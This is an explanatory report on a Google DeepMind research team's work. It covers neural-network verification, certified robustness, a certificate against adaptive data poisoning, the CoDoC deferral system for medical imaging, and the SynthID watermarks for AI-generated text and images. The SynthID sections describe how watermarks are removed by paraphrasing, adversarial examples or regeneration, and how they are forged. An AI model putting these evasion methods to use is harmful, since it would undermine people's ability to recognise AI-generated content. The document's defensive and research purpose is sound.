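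The researchers trained the network on the hardest signals they could find. At each step they drew a random signal whose non-zero entries were all either ε or 1, because the hardest cases tended to have this form in practice. They also ran an attack, a search that altered a signal to increase the network's error. To keep the signal valid, the attack clipped every value to between ε and 1, kept the l largest and set the rest to zero. The researchers trained on whichever of the two signals the network handled worse, and added the IBP-R penalty from 2022 to make the later proof easier.

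The verifier replaces the network with linear functions that bound its scores from below and above. Next, it finds the smallest value a linear function c·x can take over all valid signals. Checking every pattern of non-zero entries would take far too long, so the verifier calculates the smallest contribution each entry could make if it were non-zero, which is εcᵢ when cᵢ is positive and cᵢ when cᵢ is negative. It then adds up the l smallest contributions.

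For example, take c = (2, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and one non-zero entry. The smallest contributions are:

- first entry: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2;
- second entry: 1 × (−1) = −1;
- third entry: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The minimum is the smallest of these, −1, at the signal (0, 1, 0). With two non-zero entries it would be −1 + 0.05 = −0.95. A cruder method that ignored the number of non-zero entries and allowed each one to be anything from 0 to 1 would also return −1 with one non-zero entry. The benefit of using the number of non-zero entries is clearer for the maximum. With one non-zero entry the maximum is 2, from the signal (1, 0, 0), while the cruder method would return 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. This slack would accumulate over a whole network.

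The first bound is often too loose to prove the statement. The verifier then uses branch and bound, splitting the problem by the pattern of non-zero entries rather than by the network's internal units. Bunel and colleagues had sampled 5,000 smaller cases and found that the bound was much tighter when fewer patterns remained possible.

The verifier splits the problem into cases by the position of the next non-zero entry, taken in order, so each new case fixes one more non-zero entry. With 50 entries, five of them non-zero, there are 2,118,760 patterns (the paper's figure of about two billion is wrong), and only a tenth of them have a non-zero value at any given position. Splitting on whether one chosen entry is zero therefore works badly, because it leaves nine tenths of the patterns in one branch. If the whole pattern is fixed and the bound is still too loose, the verifier halves the range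 of possible values and continues. It also tries a sample signal in each case and stops if the network gets one wrong.

Bunel and colleagues verified every network completely for signals of 30, 40 and 50 entries, five of them non-zero. Proving that a zero entry gets a negative score took longer than proving that a non-zero one gets a positive score, because far more patterns are compatible with a zero. Proofs were also slower with fewer measurements. Verification became much faster when the researchers trained the table A together with the network. They also handled a variant in which some measurements show only whether a sum exceeds a threshold, verifying signals of 15 entries with five ordinary measurements and four threshold ones.

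They argue for using a neural network because it is fast and flexible. A verified network recovers a signal in milliseconds, while traditional solvers take seconds. A new type of measurement requires new training data and some changes to the verifier, but not a new algorithm with its own proof. In one setting, with 30 entries and 15 measurements, the network was provably correct, while basis pursuit, a standard method, failed on at least one signal. That comparison somewhat favours the network because basis pursuit doesn't use the minimum size ε. A network also has to be trained and verified again whenever the table A or the size of the problem changes.

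The largest problem Bunel and colleagues solved had 50 unknown numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and verification time rose with the size of the signal. They thought they had "just scratched the surface" and proposed applying the same approach to other mathematical tasks. They ran their experiments on JaxVerify, a public toolkit that Bunel, Uesato, Stanforth, Dvijotham and three colleagues had released in 2020. It was one of the public tools the 2019 post had called for, and Google DeepMind was still using it four years later.

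### Certificates against other threats

Dvijotham also worked on guarantees that do not require analysing the inside of the network. One approach is randomised smoothing, which he had studied with Kohli in 2020. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a classifier on each copy, and takes the most common label. A theorem guarantees that no alteration to the image below a certain size can change the result, and that size is larger when more of the copies receive the same label. Most classifiers handle noisy images badly, so earlier researchers had trained special ones.

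Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the extra training by using existing models. They removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained for that task, and passed the cleaned image to a standard classifier. On ImageNet they certified 71.1% of images against alterations of total size 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the previous best. Ordinary accuracy was 82.8%. At a total size of 3, they certified 13.1%, several points below the best competing method.

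These numbers are far higher than the 13.30% in the expressive-losses paper, but the two guarantees are different. "Total size" here means the Euclidean length of the whole change. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a length of 0.5 comes to about 0.0013 per value, a third of the 1/255 allowed per pixel in the other paper. The guarantee is also statistical. It is based on 10,000 noisy samples per image, holds with high probability, and covers the noise-and-vote procedure rather than the classifier alone. However, network size hardly matters for this method. The diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, while De Palma and colleagues' 2022 networks had about two million.

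Dvijotham's 2025 certificate covers data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. This is a growing concern for models that learn from unknown users' feedback. Previous certificates assumed that the attacker alters part of the data once, before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which Dvijotham co-wrote with Bose and Lessard, considers an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts. The researchers computed proven limits on the damage such an attacker can do and used them to design algorithms that resist it.

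### How many papers, and by whom

The most complete count comes from Dvijotham's dblp page. The table counts papers whose main subject is proving or certifying properties of neural networks, including statistical guarantees. The last two columns overlap because most of the conference papers first came out as preprints.

| Year | All conference papers | Conference papers on verification | New preprints on verification |
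|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Of Dvijotham's conference papers, 14 of 23 were about verification from 2018 to 2021, compared with four of 20 from 2022 to 2024. His preprints on verification fell much less, from 12 in the first four years to eight in the next three. He kept writing about verification at nearly the same rate, but most of his new work was on other subjects.

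The larger change was in who wrote the papers with Dvijotham, as a team's programme became a collaboration among a few people, many of them outside the company. Four of the team's seven named members co-wrote the 2021 paper on probabilistic specifications. None of the eight verification preprints from 2022 to 2024 had more than two, and when there were two, they were always Dvijotham and Stanforth. Bunel and Kumar co-wrote four of the eight, including one on certifying the errors of networks that solve physics equations. On the other four, Dvijotham was the only person from the team or its regular co-authors. University researchers often led the work, as De Palma and Suhas Kotha of Carnegie Mellon did. Even so, four of the expressive-losses paper's six authors were at Google DeepMind, as was Bunel, the first author of the compressed sensing paper.

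It is unclear whether Google DeepMind published any verification papers later in 2025 or in 2026. The dblp list covers only Dvijotham's papers and ends in March 2025. Its only new verification paper from that year is the poisoning certificate, which concerns learning algorithms. ML Anthology's *Dvijotham, Krishnamurthy* lists no papers after 2023, but it omits the expressive-losses paper, which appeared at a major conference in 2024, so the gap is not evidence that he stopped publishing. The compressed sensing paper of May 2024 is the latest verification paper known to have come from Google DeepMind staff.

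## Reliable AI for medical images

There is no complete specification of what cancer looks like to prove a detector against, but a biopsy can later show whether the detector was right about a particular patient. From 2022, Dvijotham, Stanforth and Cemgil worked with Kohli and Google's health researchers on using such results to help decide, for each patient, whether a hospital should trust the model or ask a doctor. Gowal, Rebuffi and Wiles worked on the related problem of classifiers losing accuracy on patients unlike those in their training data.

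### Learning when to defer

Doctors and diagnostic models make different mistakes, so a hospital that could pick the right one for each patient would do better than with either alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, described a system called CoDoC that makes this choice. *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. CoDoC learns from three facts about each patient in a set of past cases:

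- the diagnostic model's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is);
- a clinician's reading of the same image;
- the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

It uses these records, not the images, to learn the ranges of scores in which clinicians do better than the model. If a new patient's score falls inside one of those ranges, the image goes to a clinician; otherwise, the model's answer is used.

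"Better" here combines two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC maximises λ · sensitivity + (1 − λ) · specificity. The gain from deferring at a score z is then

A(z) = λ · p₁(z) · [c₁(z) − m(z)] + (1 − λ) · p₀(z) · [c₀(z) − (1 − m(z))].

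p₁ and p₀ describe how common the score is among people with and without the disease. The clinician's chance of being right at that score is c₁ for people with the disease and c₀ for people without it. m is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if it does not. Dvijotham and colleagues call A the advantage function and proved that the best strategy is to defer to the clinician wherever A is positive.

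As a made-up example, suppose the records cover 100 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it, the model flags anyone who scores 0.5 or more, and λ is 0.5.

| Score | Model's answer | With disease | Clinician flags | Without disease | Clinician clears | Gain from deferring (points) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | No disease | 4 | 2 | 700 | 665 | −0.75 | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | No disease | 16 | 12 | 200 | 180 | +5.0 | Clinician |
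| 0.5 to 0.8 | Disease | 30 | 27 | 80 | 60 | +1.5 | Clinician |
| 0.8 to 1 | Disease | 50 | 42 | 20 | 12 | −3.4 | Model |

In the range from 0.2 to 0.5, the model misses all 16 patients with the disease and correctly clears all 200 without it. The clinician would find 12 of the 16, raising sensitivity by 12 points, but would wrongly flag 20 of the 200, lowering specificity by 2 points. Giving each change half weight, the net gain is 5 points. Over all four ranges, the model alone has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the clinician alone has 83% and 91.7%. The combination reaches 89% and 94%, and the clinician reads only 326 of the 1,100 images.

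The ranges depend on λ. At λ = 0.9, where missing a disease matters much more than a false alarm, the lowest range goes to the clinician and the range from 0.5 to 0.8 goes back to the model.

Real scores do not fall into four ranges, and there may be few patients with the disease to learn from. An earlier method searched for the score thresholds that worked best on past cases. Ridley, in *Radiologists and AI*, describes a test of a similar approach on nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. Many different thresholds can fit the same small set of records equally well, and the search provides no basis for choosing among them. Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed the records into continuous curves before computing A(z), which gives definite points where the advantage changes sign. They used separate cases to choose the amount of smoothing. With plenty of data, the two methods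 gave nearly identical results. The smoothed version did better on a small American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

CoDoC uses only the diagnostic model's score, so that model does not need retraining. Regulators often require a medical model to stay exactly as they approved it, and manufacturers might not let outsiders change it. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) wrote in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that they wanted a system that would run on one computer and typically learn from a few hundred examples. Training the two models together might give better results, but few hospitals could do it.

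### Results in breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In British screening two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement. The American comparisons used a single reader. The table shows the versions of CoDoC tuned to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity first and specificity second.

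| Data | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With deferral | Readings by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% | From 2.1 to 0.7 per woman |
| US community centre, one reader | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% | 55% fewer |
| New York hospital, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% | 53% fewer |

The headline result for England was 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians than with double reading, at the same rate of detection. The specificities in the 2022 preprint imply a slightly smaller drop in false positives, from 3.9 to 3.1 in every 100 women without cancer. That is about a fifth, or roughly 200 women in this group. Dvijotham and Cemgil's claim that the improvement came "without missing any true positives" is too strong. The detection rates matched, but both methods missed nearly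 a third of the cancers, and not necessarily the same ones.

CoDoC could also refer cases to one reader instead of two, which required 0.15 readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues called its accuracy in this setup superior to double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, about three points lower. In their statistical tests, they counted a rate as no worse if it fell within a five-point margin, which is large for missed cancers.

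The US community centre was a harder test, because the diagnostic model had not been trained on patients from there and did worse than in England. The researchers retrained only the deferral part, on local cases, and false positives fell by about 27% compared with the single reader. An abstract on Google Research's site gives 32% for a large American dataset, with the same 55% cut in workload. According to the researchers, 40 local cases were enough for the system to beat both the model and the clinicians. In New York, with another developer's model, false positives fell by about 41%. But that test set had only about 30 cancers, so the readers and CoDoC, both with a sensitivity of 96.7%, each missed one.

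CoDoC also improved the results of every individual reader in the English test data, including those whose decisions it had not learned from. Although it had no information about age, it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model gave more false alarms than the reader. It recovered much of the lost specificity in that group but did not beat the reader.

### When deferring does not help

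The researchers also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray result determines who gets a laboratory test for the disease. Five companies' models had analysed the images, and CoDoC cut false positives by 5–15% for three of them but did not improve the two strongest.

To find out whether their method was at fault, the researchers let the system use up to ten ranges of scores and trained it directly on the test cases. Training on test cases is normally cheating, but here it gives an upper limit on how well any method based on the score could perform. For the two strongest models, that limit was barely above the model's own performance. A hospital could run the same check before paying for such a system.

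All the results described so far were calculated from old records, and no patient's care changed. The researchers assumed that clinicians read the images without seeing the model's answer, but in practice many do see it, and it can bias them. Clinicians may also read uncertain cases differently when they receive no others. One of the American datasets had more cancers than is usual in screening. Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies, and Google's *Repository for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians (CoDoC)* (2023), which holds the code, forbids any clinical use of it.

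A more basic weakness is that CoDoC handles all patients with the same score the same way, so it cannot detect when the model is confidently wrong about one of them. In the made-up example, four patients with the disease score below 0.2, and no clinician looks at their images.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), by researchers elsewhere, cites CoDoC and applies a similar decision model to liver scarring. In that study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI model was better at finding early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%. Because the study tested a new system on another disease, it does not replicate CoDoC's breast-screening results. It is unclear whether anyone has tested CoDoC itself on patients as they arrive.

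The reduction in work may also be CoDoC's hardest benefit to defend in court. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), a legal article, distinguishes tools that improve diagnosis from tools that mainly save time, and argues that relying on the second kind is riskier. CoDoC does both, and the version that saves the most work leaves the most images without a human reader.

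Members of the old team also studied how AI and doctors could write radiology reports together. Tanno, Huang and colleagues, including Dathathri and Welbl, had 16 radiologists compare reports written by a model with those written by people, according to the 2023 abstract on Google Research's site. In over 60% of cases, at least one of two radiologists preferred the model's report. This is a low bar, because two radiologists choosing at random would meet it 75% of the time. When clinicians revised the model's drafts, at least one radiologist rated the result as good as or better than a report written by a clinician alone in 80% of the Indian hospital cases and 60% of the American intensive-care cases.

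### Training on generated images

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to improve the diagnostic model itself, which CoDoC leaves unchanged. Gowal, Kohli, Cemgil and Rebuffi were co-authors. A classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another, and worse for groups of patients who were rare in its training data. More images of those patients would help, but they may be expensive or impossible to get, so the researchers generated some.

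They first trained a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that Carlini and colleagues had used to remove noise, on medical images. Next they had it produce new images for a given diagnosis and, in two of the three areas, a given hospital or group of patients. They kept each diagnosis as common as it was in the real data but generated equal numbers from each hospital or group. Finally they trained the classifier on a mixture of the two kinds of image, with the objective

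α · (average loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (average loss on generated images).

The best share of generated images was 50% for tissue slides, 75% for skin photographs and 100% for chest X-rays.

The task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue slides that hospitals stain differently. Training with both generated images and random colour changes raised accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% relative to a classifier trained with neither. The gain was 3.2% relative to a classifier trained with only the colour changes, so that simple, familiar technique accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Generated images helped most when few labelled slides were available.

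**Chest X-rays.** The researchers trained on 201,055 American X-rays and tested on 17,723 from another collection. The average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031. The gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% on the original collection. The other collection had no race labels, so the researchers could not check whether the racial gap shrank there too.

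The skin classifier sorted photographs into 27 conditions, three of them high-risk cancers. In the most lopsided experiment, the training data held at most 100 examples from the rarer sex. Adding generated images raised sensitivity to the three cancers by 27.3% on patients similar to those in the training data and by 63.5% on Australian patients, where the gap between the sexes also became 7.5 times smaller. The Australian gains were larger partly because the sex that was rare in training was common there. The image generator had also seen unlabelled Australian photographs, so this was an easier test than a completely unfamiliar clinic would have been. The chest X-ray generator had no comparable access to images from its test setting.

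Three dermatologists each checked 488 of the generated skin images and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists looking at real photographs. Ktena and colleagues warned that a biased generator could worsen a classifier's bias, and that generated images should not replace collecting real data.

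In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, a Stanford-led group (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more broadly on chest X-rays. They generated 565,000 X-rays and tested classifiers on more than 137,000 real ones from five institutions. Mixing real and generated images, as Ktena and colleagues had done for slides and skin, improved performance by 2.7% on average, but made no significant difference at the hospital that supplied the training data or on one of the four outside collections. Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards improved performance by 6.5% and reduced the gap between groups in missed diagnoses by 19.3%. Classifiers trained only on generated images did slightly worse than the real-data baseline at the original hospital but better on three of the outside collections, which supports the finding that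 generated images help most on unfamiliar data. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) uses the same approach.

### What carried over from the team's programme

Of the seven aims, the call for specifications beyond tiny pixel changes fared best. Both studies directly measured missed cancers and false alarms, which are real harms. CoDoC also resembles the learned evaluators that Kohli and colleagues had wanted, because it is a small trained model that estimates when a larger one is reliable. Its code is public.

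The medical imaging work dropped the earlier requirement that a property hold for every input. CoDoC's optimality proof applies only to averages over a population, and it assumes that the estimated curves are right. A sensitivity of 68.3% does not guarantee a correct result for any particular woman. The tests under changed conditions were serious, but they used data from whichever hospitals had supplied it, and nobody searched for the conditions under which the systems would do worst. Ktena and colleagues came closer to a worst case by comparing the best-served and worst-served groups, although each group's result is still an average.

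Dvijotham's ServiceNow page lists work on clinical deferral under human-AI collaboration, next to research on collecting human feedback for alignment, rather than under his "Certifiably Secure AI" project.

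## SynthID: marking AI-generated text and images

Of the team's seven members and eight regular co-authors, at least nine later worked on SynthID, Google DeepMind's system for hiding a watermark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that a detector can recognise them.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, described the text system. The paper's 24 authors include four members of the team (Kohli, Gowal, Stanforth and Huang) and four regular co-authors (Dathathri, Welbl, Bunel and Cemgil). *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described the image system. Gowal led that work, and the other eight core contributors included Bunel and Rebuffi. According to ML Anthology, five of those eight had written papers on robustness or verification with Gowal by 2021.

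SynthID belongs to Kohli's unit, but Gowal and colleagues credit Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with starting it. The team already had some experience of the problem, because Dvijotham and Kohli had co-written a 2020 paper on tracing the origin of altered digital media with Jamie Hayes, later a core contributor to the image system.

### How the text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID changes only the draw:

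1. A hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking number, combines the last four tokens with a secret key. The result is the seed for this step.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. The scores look random, but anyone with the key and the same four tokens can compute them again.
3. The program draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A tournament with m rounds needs 2ᵐ candidates.
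4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

For example, suppose a model is completing a sentence about the weather and has three options. The last column shows each option's chance of winning a two-round tournament with these scores.

| Token | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Chance of winning |
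|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 50% | 0 | 1 | 36.25% |
| warm | 30% | 1 | 0 | 20.25% |
| cold | 20% | 1 | 1 | 43.5% |

The program draws four candidates, say "sunny", "warm", "sunny" and "cold". In the first round, "warm" and "cold" each beat one "sunny" by 1 to 0. In the second, "cold" beats "warm" by 1 to 0, so the model outputs "cold".

The last column comes from multiplying each token's probability p by 1 + g − G in each round, where g is the token's score and G is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. In the first round G is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so "cold" rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. In the second round G is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, and "cold" rises again to 0.3 × 1.45 = 0.435.

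After four different tokens, "cold" might score 0 twice and become less likely. Over all possible seeds, g and G both average one half, so the factor 1 + g − G averages 1 and each token keeps its original probability on average. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion and proved it for tournaments with two candidates per match. Larger matches leave a stronger signal but alter the model's probabilities.

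If the same four tokens occur twice in a response, they produce the same seed and the same bias, which can make a model repeat itself. SynthID therefore skips the tournament when it has already used those four tokens in the response. This extends non-distortion to a whole response, but different answers to the same question still become somewhat more alike.

The experiments used 30 rounds, so a literal tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every token. A program can update the whole list of probabilities instead. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's openly available models, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

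To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute the seeds, then averages the scores of the text's tokens over all rounds. In the example, "cold" contributes two 1s. The detector doesn't need the language model. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because its writer chose the words without regard to the scores. Marked text averages higher.

### What the text experiments found

Dathathri and colleagues ran their main test of quality on Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Few chatbot users rate answers, but there is no obvious reason this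 would hide a difference between the two groups. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The researchers tested detection separately from the live experiment, by giving Gemma and Mistral models questions that need answers several sentences long. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human answers, then measured the share of watermarked answers it caught.

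The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. With 30 rounds, a 50-token text has 1,500 scores and a 200-token text has 6,000. If the scores are independent, the average for unwatermarked text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.013 in the shorter text and 0.006 in the longer one. A small excess over 0.5 that could be chance in a short message is therefore much stronger evidence of a watermark in an essay.

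Predictable text is harder to mark. If the model is almost certain of the next token, nearly all the candidates in the tournament are the same, so picking a winner adds little signal. With the weather probabilities above, the rule gives an average first-round score of 0.655 over all seeds. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the average is only 0.505. A factual answer with one obvious wording may carry almost no watermark. Larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to be more certain, so the signal could weaken as models improve.

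At equal lengths, SynthID detected more marked text than Gumbel sampling, the best earlier method that preserves quality. Its advantage was largest for predictable text and small for unpredictable text. The main results used a detector trained on examples to weigh the scores, which works better than a plain average. The detector could also leave doubtful texts unclassified, which let it identify 95% of the marked texts among the rest while wrongly flagging 1% of the unmarked ones.

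If a university checked 10,000 honest essays with a detector that had a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly accuse about 100 students.

### How the image watermark works

For images, Google DeepMind adds the watermark after a model has finished generating the picture. One detector can then cover every image generator the company uses, now or later. The system consists of two neural networks: an encoder E, which alters the image slightly, and a decoder D, which decides whether an image carries the mark. Gowal and colleagues train them to minimise the average, over images x and edits T, of

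loss(D(T(E(x))), marked) + loss(D(T(x)), unmarked),

on condition that the visible difference between x and E(x) is at most ε. The decoder has to recognise the mark after someone edits the picture, and must not find one in an edited picture that never had it. A second task is to recover a hidden message, which can show which company or model produced the image.

The team's robustness specifications also used ε for the largest permitted change. An attacker makes such a change to fool a network, whereas the SynthID encoder makes one that the decoder should detect but people should not notice.

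Automatic measures of image quality often missed obvious flaws, so the researchers relied on people. In internal tests, colleagues saw the marked and unmarked versions of an image side by side and had to say which was marked. The goal was for their accuracy to be within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers listed 30 everyday edits that the mark must survive, including rotating, flipping, cropping, compressing and brightening an image, adding noise, applying photo filters, and placing text or logos on top. They tested SynthID-O, the version for outside companies, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average share of marked images that the detector caught under the strongest edits, when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. The best rival in each row was WAM, a system from Meta.

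| Edits | SynthID-O | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30, at greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations only, at greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google chose the edits and designed its system to survive them, so the comparison probably favours SynthID. Testing edits at their "greatest strength" is also less demanding than testing the true worst case, because a network can be more vulnerable to a slight rotation than to a quarter turn, as Gowal and colleagues note.

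### Attacks and what they owe to adversarial examples

Some people will try to defeat the watermark on purpose, either by removing it so that a fake passes as real or by forging it so that a genuine photograph looks fake. Because the decoder is a neural network, adversarial examples can do both. The attacker may not need access to the decoder, since small changes that fool a substitute network the attacker trained often fool the decoder too. Redrawing the picture with a different image generator can also erase the watermark.

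The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. Someone with a copy of the decoder can search directly for changes that defeat it, while someone who can only submit images and see the result needs many attempts. Having both marked and unmarked versions of the same image also makes attacks much easier.

Gowal and colleagues used red teaming to find relevant attacks and added them to their automatic tests. They aimed to withstand stronger attacks than they expected to face. Their defences start with training on many kinds of edits and may include adversarial training, which the Robust and Verified AI team had also used. They found it enough to resist attackers with limited information and computing power. They wrote that training against the true worst case "remains largely unsolved" and that perfect security is impossible.

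SynthID meets much of the standard the 2019 team set. It has a stated requirement, and the researchers looked hard for inputs that violate it and trained the networks to resist them. However, the published figures cover only the 30 everyday edits, so outsiders can't tell how often deliberate attacks succeed. The networks were also trained for good results on average, which was not enough to meet the old specifications.

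### Which guarantees are proved

Formal verification would require a proof that the detector recognises a marked image after every permitted edit, and nobody has produced one. For text, the proof of non-distortion concerns quality, not detection. It covers the procedure for choosing tokens, so it applies to a language model of any size without an analysis of the network.

Gowal and colleagues use a statistical test that guarantees a limit on false alarms for images. They collect unmarked images in advance and compare the decoder's score for a new image with its scores for that collection. If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0005. A system that flags only images with a p-value of 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in 1,000 on average. A similar test against marked images limits misses, and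 the system can abstain in unclear cases.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works, but it assumes that new images resemble the ones collected in advance, which an attacker deliberately prevents. If the collection includes several edited versions of each image, the guaranteed limit on the error rate doubles, although the researchers never saw such an increase in practice. The text system can also provide p-values, but Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold from measured error rates instead.

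### Objections and replies

The most common objection to text watermarks is that rewriting removes them. When another language model paraphrases a marked passage, most of the four-token sequences change, so the detector computes the wrong seeds. Dathathri and colleagues accept that paraphrasing weakens the watermark, but reply that it usually changes the text significantly. That is a weak answer for essays or propaganda, whose users may not care about the exact wording.

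Theoretical results also favour attackers. Gowal and colleagues cite one paper on the impossibility of strong watermarking for generative models and another arguing that generative AI can provably remove invisible image watermarks. They aim to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible, and do not claim to stop every one.

Forgery may be more harmful than removal, because it could discredit genuine evidence. SynthID-Image makes each mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied from one image should not work on another. A company could also store a numerical fingerprint of each image it generates and accept a mark only if the fingerprint matches. Gowal and colleagues cite a 2021 robustness paper by Gowal, Huang, Kohli and two others for computing such fingerprints, so this idea came directly from the team's earlier work.

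Critics also object to the secret key. Anyone who has the key to a text watermark could use it to forge or avoid the mark, so the owner must keep it private and everyone else must trust the owner's verdict. Google can slow attackers down by limiting how often people query its detector. Gowal and colleagues want to use cryptographic signatures to let the public check marks without a secret, but that is still a research problem and the subject of a 2025 paper Gowal co-wrote, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*.

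Even a perfect watermark would miss content from systems that don't use it, and developers can't force people who run open models on their own computers to apply one. When Google DeepMind extended SynthID to text and video in May 2024, its announcement (2024) said the system "isn't a silver bullet".

### Deployment up to late 2026

SynthID began in August 2023 as a trial for some Google Cloud customers, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google opened a detection portal to selected testers in May 2025, when SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could use the app to check an image for Google's watermark. By May 2026 SynthID had marked at least 100 billion items, and OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs had agreed to adopt it, as Nvidia had already done, according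 to The National (2026).

On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a separate public website for checking content in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can use it, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Google καθιστά προσβάσιμο το εργαλείο επαλήθευσης περιεχομένου με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The same report puts the total marked with SynthID at over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao among the partners whose marks the website recognises, with Apple to follow. Wider access makes SynthID more useful, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed a mark.

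Users submit about a million checks a day, according to The Geek's *Google запустила сайт для проверки изображений, видео и аудио на ИИ*, but Google does not disclose the detector's accuracy. At the 0.1% false-positive rate from the image experiments, the detector would wrongly flag about a million of every billion unmarked images. Google warns against treating a missing mark as proof that a person made the content, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*.

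SynthID is less developed for text than for images. Google has used the text watermark in Gemini since 2024 and has released the code so that other developers can add it to their own models, but the public website can't check text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content recognisable to machines. OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT's answers only for users in the EU, according to UNIAN. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's forum, a small European game developer asked whether text that programs request directly from Gemini is marked. The developer had found documentation only for the Gemini app and website, so this remains unclear.

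## Testing language models and grading their reasoning

In 2021, Uesato, Huang, Welbl and Dathathri began working on the text that large language models produce. They ran into the problem that nobody has a definitive record of which texts are harmful to check judgments against. By contrast, the owner of a watermark detector can check its results, because the owner knows which texts carry the mark.

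The move to language models was gradual. Huang, Stanforth, Welbl and Kohli co-wrote a 2020 paper on sentiment bias in language models, and Dathathri published a method for steering a model's output the same year. Kohli co-wrote the group's 2021 paper on toxic text but none of the later ones described here. By 2022 the group was working with alignment researchers. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, known for a 2018 proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, co-wrote all four of the 2022 DeepMind papers described below.

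### Removing toxic text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to stop a model with 1.4 billion parameters from writing toxic text. They took their definition from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit had trained on online comments. It counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers tried three methods:

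- filtering the training data, which at the strictest setting kept only 22% of the documents;
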